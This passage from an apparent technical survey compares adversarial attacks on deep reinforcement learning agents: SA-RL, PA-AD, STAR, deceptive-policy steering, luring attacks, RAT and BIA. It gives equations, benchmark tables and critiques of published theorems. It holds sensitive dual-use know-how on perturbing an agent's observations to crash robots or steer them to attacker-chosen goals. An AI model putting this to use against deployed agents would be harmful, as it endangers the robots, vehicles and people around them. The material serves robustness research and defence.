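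McMahan and colleagues extended this analysis to attacks on states, actions and rewards as well as observations in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They proved that an attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker who doesn't know the dynamics can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of samples. Computing the best defence, however, is NP-hard in general.

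These guarantees help only when the attacker can list the states. Suppose an attacker in an Atari game can raise each of the victim's 28,224 inputs by one brightness level, lower it by one, or leave it unchanged. The attacker can then choose among $3^{28{,}224}$ observations for a single true state, a number with more than 13,000 digits. For images, and for robots with continuous sensor readings, the attacker must use an approximate solution.

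### The first trained attackers

Russo and Proutiere trained their attackers mainly with DDPG, an algorithm for problems with continuous actions. An actor network outputs the perturbation, and its final layer shrinks the perturbation if it is longer than $\epsilon$. A critic network estimates the attacker's Q-function. The attacker needs to observe only the true states and the victim's rewards.

An attacker with more access can make the problem easier. For a victim that takes a single definite action $\pi(\hat{s})$ on seeing $\hat{s}$, Russo and Proutiere showed that

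$$Q^{\text{attacker}}(s, \hat{s}) = -Q^{\pi_h}(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$$

The attacker's value for showing $\hat{s}$ is minus the disturbed Q-value of the action that $\hat{s}$ brings about. An attacker who can observe the victim's actions therefore needs to learn one value per action instead of one per false observation. If it also has the victim's weights, it can train its own weights $\phi$ by the chain rule:

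$$\nabla_\phi J = -\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q^{\pi_h}(s,a) \, \nabla_{\hat{s}} \pi(\hat{s}) \, \nabla_\phi h_\phi(s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's own return, $\hat{s} = h_\phi(s)$ and $a = \pi(\hat{s})$. The first two factors are the ones the corrected critic attack uses, with the disturbed Q-function in place of the clean one.

The experiments compared these attackers with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues on four small control tasks. The table gives the average change in discounted reward, at a budget of 0.05, for the victim each attacker had trained against.

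| Task | Gradient attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | −14.5% | −49.9% |
| Cartpole | −6.3% | −16.5% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | −1.0% | −10.4% |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | +0.4% | −17.9% |

The trained attacker did more damage on every task. The gradient attack had almost no effect on the two continuous tasks, but this may be partly due to the flaw in its original form that Zhang and colleagues later corrected. The gap on those two tasks therefore probably overstates the value of training.

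Russo and Proutiere also tested each attacker against victims it had not trained on and saw no real difference, but their results for discrete MountainCar suggest there was one. The average loss across three victims was 28.5%, compared with 49.9% for the victim the attacker had trained on. A trained attacker can exploit patterns in one policy's behaviour that other policies may not share.

On images, they simplified the problem by hand, reducing each frame of Pong to four numbers: the heights of the two paddles and the two coordinates of the ball. The attacker could change one of these numbers by one pixel, so it had only eight alterations to choose from. Within 500 training episodes, it lowered the victim's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum. This worked because a person could tell which four numbers describe a game of Pong, but no such list exists for a camera image of a kitchen.

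The per-frame attack can also help a trained attacker learn. The attacker learns by trying random perturbations, most of which do nothing useful. Russo and Proutiere therefore sometimes mixed the random noise with a gradient that pushes the victim towards its least likely action, mainly when the victim strongly preferred one action. On MountainCar, where each step subtracts 1 from the score and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, the victim scored −103 without an attack, −135 under a gradient attack, −163 against an attacker that had explored with plain noise, and −174 against one that had also used the gradient. Russo and Proutiere note that the improvement depends strongly on the settings.

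### SA-RL

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied the same idea to the MuJoCo robots. Later papers call their attack SA-RL. The attacker is a neural network that reads the true state and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$, and it trains as follows:

1. In state $s$, draw $\Delta$ from the attacker's current policy.
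2. Clip $s + \Delta$ to the budget to get $\hat{s}$, and show it to the victim.
3. Let the victim act, and observe its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
4. Store $(s, \Delta, -r, s')$ as one step of the attacker's experience.
5. After a batch of steps, update the attacker with PPO, and repeat.

The attacker never uses the victim's gradients or even its action probabilities. It only has to run the victim and observe the reward, so the attack works on a black-box victim.

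Zhang and colleagues first tried the idea on a small grid world with one goal, worth +1, and several traps, worth −1. They computed the victim's policy and the attack exactly, without neural networks. The attacker could shift the observed position by only one square, yet it repeatedly made the agent walk into a trap. With no network to exploit, the attack worked because a policy that was optimal for accurate observations was dangerous when they were wrong.

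The robot experiments had a similar result. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, reduced the four-legged Ant's return from 5,687 to 268 and HalfCheetah's from 7,117 to 489. The robots nearly stopped moving. SA-RL brought the returns down to −872 and −660 by making the robots run backwards. Running backwards takes coordination, so the attacker had to use the victim's skill at moving, much as the attacker in the staircase example has to let the robot walk out of the bedroom. The results for both attacks are the best over several training settings, so in principle neither gains from having more attempts, though an attacker with time for only one attempt would usually do worse.

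SA-RL has difficulty with image observations because its network must output one number for every number in the victim's observation. That means 11 outputs for Hopper and 111 for Ant, but 28,224 for an Atari victim, which has at most 18 actions to choose from.

An untrained attacker has very little to learn from, because it starts with random signs and almost nothing it tries visibly affects the reward. In a linear unit with 28,224 inputs and weights of equal size $m$, a perturbation with random signs typically moves the output by only $\sqrt{28{,}224}\,\epsilon m = 168\,\epsilon m$, because most of the changes cancel. The perturbation that FGSM finds in one step moves it by $28{,}224\,\epsilon m$.

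### PA-AD: a director and an actor

Sun and colleagues' 2021 attack, PA-AD, has two parts. The director, a reinforcement-learning agent, works out which action would hurt the victim most in the long run, which requires experience of the environment. The actor, an ordinary gradient attack, needs only the victim's network to work out which pixels to change to bring that action about.

At each step of training:

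1. The director looks at the true state and proposes a change in the victim's behaviour.
2. The actor searches within the budget for the false observation that best produces this change.
3. The victim acts on the false observation, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state.
4. The director stores the state, its proposal, the reward $-r$ and the new state, and updates its policy.

The director's proposal depends on the kind of victim. If the victim always plays its top action, the director names a target action, and the actor tries to raise that action's probability as far as possible above that of the most probable alternative. If the victim has continuous actions, the director names a target such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as it can. If the victim draws its action at random from a short list, the director proposes a direction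 in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. For the household robot, the direction $(-1, +1, 0)$ would mean less stepping forward and more turning left.

Going as far as possible in the chosen direction is justified because the expected return in any one state is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the action probabilities. If a small shift in those probabilities lowers the return, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it proportionally more. The director therefore only has to learn the direction. Sun and colleagues use this argument to prove that the best director, working with a perfect actor, produces the strongest attack possible within the budget.

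The proof requires an actor that solves its problem exactly and a director that finds its optimal policy. Neither condition holds in practice. The actor usually takes a single FGSM step, and the director is a neural network that may stop improving too early.

For victims that act at random there is a further compromise. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the actor maximises a simpler score:

$$\|\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\| + \lambda \cos\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \hat{a}\big)$$

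The first term rewards a large change in the victim's action probabilities, and the second rewards a change along the direction $\hat{a}$ that the director chose. By default, $\lambda = 1$.

This score can rule out the strongest attack. At the bedroom door, the attacker should let the robot through. Suppose the robot steps forward there with probability 1. Leaving the observation alone scores 0. Making the robot turn left instead changes the probabilities by a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the cosine can't be lower than −1, so turning it scores at least 0.41 whatever the director outputs. An actor that maximises this score therefore turns the robot aside and keeps it in the bedroom, as the per-frame attack does. The problem doesn't arise for a victim that always plays its top action, because the director can set "step forward" as the target.

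Such cases may be uncommon in the games Sun and colleagues tested. When they varied $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 5 on Pong and Boxing, the results barely changed. Most of their experiments also used victims that always play their top action.

The table gives average scores for DQN victims in seven Atari games. SA-RL and PA-AD trained for the same number of steps, and the budgets are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

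| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 202 | 0 |

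SA-RL did hardly any better than random noise, as expected from the argument about random signs. PA-AD reduced the victim's Pong score to the lowest possible with a budget of about a twentieth of one brightness level. PA-AD has the advantage of using the victim's gradients, which SA-RL doesn't use. But SA-RL's objective is also correct for these games, so the comparison still shows that the right objective is of little use to an attacker who can't search the space of perturbations.

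On the MuJoCo robots, which have far fewer inputs, the two attacks are closer. PA-AD did more damage on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, cutting the return on Ant to −2,580, but SA-RL did more on HalfCheetah, with a return of −660 against PA-AD's −356. Because the results differ on each robot, at least one of the two attacks there must have fallen short of the strongest possible. PA-AD's figures are the best of 50 trained attackers.

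SA-RL can fall short even when the observation is small. In MountainCar, where the state has only two numbers, it reduced the victim's score to −128, while the lowest possible score is −200. PA-AD reduced it to −199.45 in the same number of steps. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the task's sparse rewards, because an attacker that tries small random perturbations gets the same reward at almost every step and can't tell which ones helped. On Cartpole, where feedback is more frequent, both attacks had the same result.

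### Planning through a model of the dynamics

An attacker can also learn the dynamics and plan ahead. It trains a network on recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. It can then simulate an attack by feeding the victim's policy a false observation, predicting the state that results from the policy's action, and repeating the process from that state. If the victim's actions are continuous, the attacker can differentiate through the whole simulation and adjust several future perturbations together.

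*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Weng et al., 2020) describes an attack that first learns a model of the system's dynamics, then searches for perturbations that would drive the victim towards a chosen bad state. On simulated tasks including a walker and a humanoid, the attack did more harm than baselines without such a model.

Planning $k$ steps ahead and using the victim's clean values after that is the same as performing $k$ sweeps of the Bellman operator, starting from those values. Two steps are enough to find the delivery robot's dock. If the trap is ten steps away and nothing on the path to it looks bad, a planner that looks five steps ahead will miss it. Looking further ahead makes the attacker rely more on the learned model, which is least accurate in the situations that matter most to the attack. Recordings of a healthy robot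 contain few examples of falls, so the attacker also needs to train the model on disturbed rollouts.

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee et al., 2020) compares a myopic attack with one that looks ahead. Both change the victim's actions directly instead of its observations. The myopic attack has a fixed budget for each step and minimises the value of the current action. The look-ahead attack has one budget for several steps and uses the dynamics to divide it among them. With the same total budget, the look-ahead attack did significantly more damage.

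Some of this advantage may come from the freedom to save budget rather than from foresight. Suppose it takes 4 units of budget to change an action enough to matter, and the attacker has 10 units for 10 steps. An attacker who must spend 1 unit per step has no meaningful effect, while one who can save can make two effective strikes, even at random moments. Isolating the value of planning would require comparing the look-ahead attack with a myopic one that can also save its budget. The result also doesn't carry over directly to attacks that use false observations, because the victim's network limits which actions those attacks can induce.

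### STAR

STAR (2025) is a more recent attempt to combine a gradient attack with control over where the victim goes. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also developed DAPGD, motivate it with a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot wobbled but reached the goal when they spread the perturbation evenly over all its sensor readings. When they concentrated the same budget on readings from the front, it ran into hazards and never got there.

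STAR therefore trains an agent to choose which readings to attack. For each state, this agent outputs a mask $M(s)$ that labels every reading as critical (1) or not (0). The perturbation is

$$\epsilon \cdot \big[\beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1 - M(s))\big] \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L\big)$$

where $L$ is a loss that measures how far the victim's output has moved from its usual action. With $\beta = 0.9$, critical readings get 90% of the full perturbation and all others get 10%. How much this helps depends on the norm. If the budget limits the total length of the perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm), the attacker can spend on the front sensors what it saves on the rear ones. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget each reading has its own limit, so saving on one frees nothing for another.

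The mask gives the agent far fewer options than SA-RL has, which should make it easier to train. But the agent controls only the strength of the attack on each reading, while the per-frame gradient still sets the sign of each change. At the bedroom door, the agent could mark every reading as unimportant and let the robot through almost undisturbed. In the corridor, the robot has to turn right for the attack to work, but the agent can only push it away from turning left, which produces a right turn only if some mask happens to have that effect. PA-AD's director can specify the right turn directly.

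Zhang and colleagues derive the rest of the design from two theorems, one giving a necessary condition for a successful attack and the other a sufficient one. Both depend on the quantity

$$\sum_s d^{\pi_h}(s) \sum_a \big[\pi_h(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Each policy's action probabilities add up to 1, so the inner sum and the whole expression are always zero. The necessary condition therefore holds for every attack, and the sufficient condition holds only where the attack leaves the victim's action probabilities unchanged, so neither theorem, as printed, helps an attacker.

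The second theorem was the basis for the claim that an attack should spread the victim's visits over many states. To encourage this, Zhang and colleagues start from the mutual information between perturbations, states and actions, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the others. After some simplification, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \Big[R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathcal{H}(\nu(\cdot \mid s_t)) + \mathcal{H}(\pi_h(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

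Here $\nu$ is the attacker's policy, the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random a choice is, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The two entropy terms favour an attacker and a victim that both behave predictably in each state. Neither term measures how widely the victim's visits are spread across states, and an attacker that added the same perturbation in every state would achieve the best possible value of the first term. STAR uses the reward term, as SA-RL does, to account for the states the victim reaches.

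STAR may still be a strong attack. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods, and choosing which sensors to attack is sensible in itself. But for the reasons above, any advantage it has is poor evidence for the theory about spreading out the victim's visits.

### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Victim's gradients | Experience of the environment | Model of the dynamics |
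|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | No, only its action probabilities | None | Exact |
| DDPG attacker | Optional | Disturbed rollouts with rewards | None |
| SA-RL | No | Disturbed rollouts with rewards | None |
| PA-AD | Yes | Disturbed rollouts with rewards | None |
| Planning with a learned model | Yes | Enough rollouts to fit the model | Learned |
| STAR | Yes | Disturbed rollouts with rewards | None |

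Gradients and experience can partly replace each other. SA-RL doesn't use the victim's gradients, so it has to search a larger space, while PA-AD uses them to shrink the director's learning problem. An attacker that plans doesn't need the victim's rewards if its target state is already known.

A single training run takes a few hours on one ordinary graphics card. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL for 5 million steps on Ant in 4.9 hours and PA-AD in 3.8 hours. On Walker2d, 2 million steps took 1.9 hours for SA-RL and 1.5 hours for PA-AD.

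Finding settings that work takes even longer. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings on Walker2d, where the clean return is 4,472. Only one of them let SA-RL bring the return below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, so the attack had little effect. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the settings brought the return below 2,000. At 1.9 hours per run, trying all 216 for SA-RL would take around 410 hours. A developer who trains one SA-RL attacker, sees little damage and concludes that the policy is robust would therefore usually be wrong.

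Once trained, SA-RL and PA-AD need less computation per attack than MAD. SA-RL produces each perturbation with one pass through a small network, and PA-AD adds a single gradient step. MAD has to run several gradient steps on every observation.

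## Choosing a bad policy first and steering the victim towards it

Attackers who train against the victim have to learn which behaviour would be disastrous and, at the same time, which false observations cause it. An attacker can instead take these one at a time, first working out how to do badly in the environment, as if controlling the robot directly, and then perturbing each observation so that the victim behaves that way. The plan covers the whole episode, but the attacker still perturbs each frame separately, as when altering an image so that a classifier gives it a chosen wrong label.

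### The two-stage attack

Qiaoben and colleagues, who showed that pushing the victim away from its own action can rescue it, proposed this as the remedy.

1. Train a new policy $\pi^-$ in the victim's environment with the sign of every reward reversed. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then looks for the policy with the lowest return of all. They call the result a deceptive policy.
2. In each state the victim reaches, use PGD to find the false observation that brings the victim's action probabilities closest to those of the deceptive policy:

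$$h(s) = \arg\min_{\|\hat{s} - s\| \le \epsilon} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) \,\|\, \pi^-(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The deceptive policy receives the true state, while the victim receives the false one. If the victim would already take the deceptive policy's action, the divergence is small and the attack barely changes the frame. This solves the bedroom door problem, because a robot trained to reach the stairs also walks through the door. The attack therefore lets the victim through, then turns it right in the corridor, which produces the worst return, −0.656.

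Training the deceptive policy requires the environment and its rewards but not the victim, so an attacker can reuse one policy against many victims. Steering a victim towards that policy then requires the victim's weights, but no longer the rewards. Qiaoben and colleagues trained five deceptive policies for each task and attacked with the one that had the median return, so that a lucky training run would not inflate the results.

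### The optimistic assumption

Value-weighted attacks assume that the victim will behave normally after the current step. The two-stage attack makes the opposite assumption, which Qiaoben and colleagues call "optimistic" because the attacker expects to succeed completely:

$$Q^{\pi_h}(s,a) \approx Q^{\pi^-}(s,a)$$

If this holds, the attacker wants the victim to take the action with the lowest $Q^{\pi^-}$ in every state. The deceptive policy already takes that action, so the attacker only has to make the victim copy the policy.

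The assumption's error is $\gamma$ times the expected difference between $V^{\pi_h}$ and $V^{\pi^-}$ in the next state. This error is zero when the attack fully succeeds and grows as the attack fails, while the opposite is true of the value-weighted attack's error.

Which error matters more depends on how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives. At the dock, the delivery robot earns −100 if it falls and 9 if it steps back, while the side gate earns it 7. Sending it to the dock therefore does more damage as long as the attacker can then make it fall more than about 1.8% of the time. The optimistic attacker always chooses the dock, so it is nearly always right. If a fall earned 6 instead, the attacker would need to succeed more than two thirds of the time, and always choosing the dock would be a poor strategy.

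### How close the imitation has to be

Qiaoben and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the return their attack leaves the victim. Write $J_{\min}$ for the lowest return of any policy. Their Lemma 1, slightly rearranged, is

$$J(\pi_h) - J_{\min} \le \hat{\alpha} + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left[\beta_1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\beta_0}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

- $\hat{\alpha}$ is the amount by which the deceptive policy's own return exceeds $J_{\min}$. It is zero if training found the worst policy.
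- $C$ measures how much one departure from the deceptive policy can matter. It has to be the largest size of that policy's advantage for any action in any state.
- $\beta_1$ is the largest relative error in any action's probability, $\max_{s,a} |\pi_h(a \mid s)/\pi^-(a \mid s) - 1|$. Its term covers wrong actions in the states that the deceptive policy itself visits.
- $\beta_0$ is the largest KL divergence that remains in any state after the attack. Its term covers the victim ending up in different states, and Pinsker's inequality supplies the square root.

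The published lemma uses a smaller $C$, the largest advantage after averaging over the attacked policy's actions. The proof of the $\beta_1$ term fails with that definition because averaging lets positive and negative advantages cancel, when their absolute values should be added.

The lemma leads to a condition under which the two-stage attack provably beats a rival. Suppose the rival leaves the victim with a return of $J_{\min} + \alpha_e$. The KL divergence can't exceed $\beta_1$, so $\beta_1$ can replace $\beta_0$ in the bound. Solving for $\beta_1$ gives

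$$\sqrt{\beta_1} < \frac{-\sqrt{2}\,\gamma C + \sqrt{2\gamma^2C^2 + 4C(\alpha_e - \hat{\alpha})(1-\gamma)^3}}{2(1-\gamma)C}$$

The proof supports the version given here, but the printed theorem has $\beta_1$ instead of $\sqrt{\beta_1}$ and omits a factor of $C$ under the root on the right.

The condition is very strict. In an example with rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect deceptive policy ($\hat{\alpha} = 0$) and $C = 1$, suppose the rival leaves the victim halfway between the lowest and highest conceivable returns. The attacked victim must then match every one of the deceptive policy's action probabilities, in every state, to within about 0.15% of its value for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.0013% for $\gamma = 0.99$. The condition is this strict because the $\beta_0$ term is multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 90 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

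No attack on a neural network comes close to the precision that the theorem's condition requires. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the attack can still succeed without meeting it. In Qiaoben and colleagues' tests, it did more damage than most of the other attacks, which is evidence for the method but not for the theorem.

Another theorem in the same paper states that attacks with a target policy can induce every behaviour that untargeted attacks can, given "an appropriate noise level". The proof removes the limit on the perturbation, so the attacker can make the victim do anything, and copying the worst policy is obviously the best attack. The problem is harder when the budget lets the attacker make the victim imitate that policy only partly.

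### When the victim can't follow the plan

Suppose an attacker can send the delivery robot to the dock but can't make it step off, because the robot's policy is too confident in its action there. The deceptive policy goes to the dock and steps off, so the two-stage attack steers the robot to the dock, where it steps back and earns 9. The value-weighted attack, which doesn't plan ahead, sends the robot to the side gate, and it earns 7.

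The attack can also fail at the first step. If the budget is too small to send the robot to the dock but large enough for the side gate or the far entrance, the attacker's best remaining choice is the gate. But the KL divergence ranks those two actions by their probability under the deceptive policy, which almost never takes either, and doesn't measure how much each lowers the robot's return. An attacker who also kept the deceptive policy's Q-function could use it to compare the two actions.

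Partial imitation causes a further problem over many steps. The deceptive policy learns mainly from the states on its own path to a bad outcome. A victim that copies it only some of the time drifts off that path, into states where the deceptive policy has had little or no training and its output may be close to arbitrary. Even if the attacker then gets the victim to take the action the deceptive policy chooses, that action may do little harm. Training the deceptive policy from a wide range of starting states would help, but the attacker still wouldn't know which of the policy's actions the victim can be made to take.

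The director in PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues, avoids this problem because it trains with the real victim and the real budget. If it selects a step off the dock and the robot steps back instead, it receives the reward for that failed attempt and learns to select something else. It therefore plans only over behaviour that the attack can produce in the victim. However, it needs a new training run for each victim and each budget.

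### Luring an agent to a chosen place

An attacker may want something more specific than a low return. For example, a thief who attacks a delivery robot wants it to take the parcel to a particular address, so making the robot fall over wouldn't help.

Lin and colleagues, whose timed attack strikes only when the victim strongly prefers one action, also built an "enchanting" attack, which lures the victim to a chosen state within a fixed number of steps. It uses a network that predicts future frames of a game from the current frames and a sequence of actions:

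1. Sample many action sequences and predict where each one would lead.
2. Keep the sequences that end closest to the target state, sample new ones similar to them, and repeat.
3. Perturb the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. Observe the state that results, and plan again from there.

The attack reportedly reached its target more than 70% of the time. The planner, like a deceptive policy, is built on the assumption that the attacker can dictate every action. Replanning after every step limits the harm from that assumption because each new plan starts from the victim's actual state, which a fixed deceptive policy may not have encountered in training.

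In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) gave the victim a new reward instead of a target state. Their victims were eight DQN policies that played Pong well. The attacker's reward was 1 each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent was there to return it. The victims hit that area by accident about 100 times in 40,000 frames.

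The attack put a second network in front of the victim to produce the perturbations. The researchers trained the two networks as a single DQN on the new reward, with the victim's part frozen. They limited the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm to about 2.8, or roughly four brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly. The attacked victims hit the middle about as often as new agents trained from scratch to do so.

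This experiment also included a two-stage attack. One of the agents trained from scratch chose an action, and a single FGSM step pushed the victim towards it. The five victims that the researchers had trained themselves took the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time, and the two-stage attack did about as well as the trained attack. Three victims that OpenAI had trained for longer took the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time. Against these, the two-stage attack did clearly worse, while the trained attack still worked.

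The pattern fits the argument about budgets, that planning without the victim works as long as the victim can follow the plan. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the steering took one gradient step with a smaller perturbation than the trained network could use. A better search might have narrowed the gap.

### Behaviour as a distribution over states and actions

An attacker who wants a car to cause a traffic jam at a certain crossing needs it to brake there. Braking is harmless elsewhere, and a car that brakes everywhere never reaches the crossing. A behaviour therefore consists of where the agent goes together with what it does there. The discounted state-action distribution describes both, by multiplying the state distribution by the action probabilities:

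$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The distribution also determines the return under any reward function, so two policies that share it are equally good for any goal that a reward can express, including the attacker's.

A per-frame loss compares only the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ of the victim and the target policy. If the attacker could reduce that loss to zero in every state, the state distributions would match too. When some error has to remain, the loss doesn't account for where it would do the least harm to the attack. Suppose the attacker wants the household robot to go to the bathroom, ten steps away. One attack gets nine steps right but fails at the junction, so the robot goes to the kitchen. Another fails at three places in the open bedroom, where the robot wastes time but then continues to the bathroom. The first attack has the lower loss over the states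 on the planned route, even though its robot spends the rest of the episode in the wrong room.

### RAT: a target learned from preferences

Some behaviours are easier to recognise than to write down as a reward. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, let the attacker specify the target by comparing recordings. Given pairs of short clips, a judge picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. A network then learns a reward that explains these choices, usually by assuming that the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

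$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total learned rewards of the two clips. A policy trained on this reward, the intention policy, plays the part of the deceptive policy, and a trained adversary perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates it.

RAT addresses the weakness of the per-frame loss by weighting states differently. The adversary learns from a stored collection of states, and RAT adjusts each state's weight during training, so that errors at a junction can count more than errors in an open room. But the weights can't change which action the attack is meant to produce in each state. If the adversary can't make the victim take that action, a higher weight only devotes more of the training to an impossible goal.

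Bai and colleagues report that, on simulated robots, RAT produced the chosen behaviours more successfully than earlier attacks. The preference labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that judges the clips in place of people, so the experiments test the attack method but not whether a person could convey a behaviour this way. RAT requires the victim's weights and usually thousands of labelled comparisons.

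### Matching the distribution directly

The behaviour-imitation attack, BIA, needs neither. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, start from recordings of the target behaviour and adapt a method from imitation learning:

1. Run the victim under the current attack and record its states and actions.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator $D(s,a)$, to tell these pairs from those in the target recordings. Its output is near 1 for pairs typical of the attacked victim and near 0 for pairs typical of the target.
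3. Reward the attacker with $-\log D(s,a)$, update it by reinforcement learning, and repeat.

The best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho^{\pi_h}(s,a)}{\rho^{\pi_h}(s,a) + \rho^{\text{target}}(s,a)}$$

If the attacked victim brakes at the crossing a third as often as the target does, $D$ is 0.25 there and the attacker earns 1.39 each time the victim brakes. If the victim brakes there three times as often as the target, $D$ is 0.75 and the attacker earns 0.29. The reward therefore pulls the victim's whole distribution towards the target's. Because the attacker collects this reward over an entire episode, it can accept a poor match now to reach states where a good match is possible later.

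The attacker trains against the running victim and doesn't need its weights. In one version, the attacker doesn't see the victim's actions either, so the discriminator compares pairs of successive states instead.

Yamabe and colleagues tested BIA on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each victim had learned the opposite of what the attacker wanted, such as opening a window that the attacker wanted closed. The attacker could change each number in the observation by up to 0.3 standard deviations. It had 20 recorded episodes of the target behavior, although four worked nearly as well.

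The comparison included "targeted PGD", which perturbs each observation separately to push the victim's action towards that of a fully trained target policy. This is the second half of the two-stage attack with a different target. The comparison also included SA-RL, trained on the reward function of the attacker's task. The table shows the percentage of 50 episodes in which the victim completed that task.

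| Attacker's task | Targeted PGD | SA-RL | BIA | BIA, actions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 8 | 100 | 72 | 74 |
| Open window | 8 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Close drawer | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close faucet | 0 | 68 | 68 | 60 |
| Open faucet | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Press handle | 16 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Pull handle | 6 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Lock door | 4 | 46 | 50 | 42 |
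| Unlock door | 0 | 68 | 64 | 62 |
| Average | 11 | 58 | 58 | 55 |

Targeted PGD succeeded in only 11% of episodes, even with access to the victim's weights and a perfect example of the target behavior. Yamabe and colleagues found that its loss stayed high at many states even after the search. Either no false observation within the budget produced the target action at those states, or PGD failed to find one. Attackers that learned over whole episodes succeeded much more often with the same budget.

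This seems to conflict with the success of the two-stage attack, which steers in the same way. The results probably differ because the attacks have different goals. There are many ways to earn a low return, so a rough copy of a disastrous policy is often disastrous too, whereas a rough copy of a policy that unlocks a door usually fails to unlock it.

Copying a target policy's distribution can also make an attack less effective. In a further test, the victims were MuJoCo robots that had learned to run at a moderate speed, and the attacker wanted them to run fast. HalfCheetah's return rose from 2,178 to 2,823 under targeted PGD, to 3,602 under BIA and to 4,023 under SA-RL, which exceeded the target policy's 3,688. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that BIA disrupts the stride of a victim that is already running well by repeatedly correcting it to run like the target. SA-RL does not need to make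 these corrections. On Hopper, though, BIA did slightly better than SA-RL, with 3,198 against 3,056.

No attack could make the victim behave too differently from how it normally does, so a better target policy helped only when the victim was able to follow it. When the attacker wanted the window closed, BIA scored 3,298 on that task by steering the victim towards a mediocre policy that scored 3,389. Switching to an expert policy that scored 4,543 raised BIA's score to 3,962. When the attacker wanted the window open, switching from a mediocre policy that scored 2,076 to an expert that scored 4,508 slightly lowered BIA's score, from 585 to 566.

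## How large the difference is on undefended and defended policies

The theory predicts that an attacker who accounts for the whole episode will do more damage than one who doesn't, but not how much more. In a broad recent comparison, Li and colleagues ran six attacks on the same victims in four MuJoCo tasks.

### Victims with no defence

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for victims trained with ordinary PPO. It omits the critic attack, which targets the wrong quantity when the victim is a PPO policy.

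| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

On Walker2d, MAD cut the return by 3% and PA-AD cut it by 93%. A developer who tested this policy with MAD alone would call it robust. MAD didn't clearly beat random noise. The average returns under MAD and random noise differed by only 121, and the MAD average is uncertain by about 95 because returns varied by 675 between episodes.

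On every task, the most damaging attack was one of the two trajectory-aware ones. SA-RL did the most damage on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD did the most on Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper, PA-AD did slightly less damage than Robust Sarsa, whose Q-function comes from clean rollouts. MAD did more damage than Robust Sarsa on HalfCheetah, but the difference could be due to chance.

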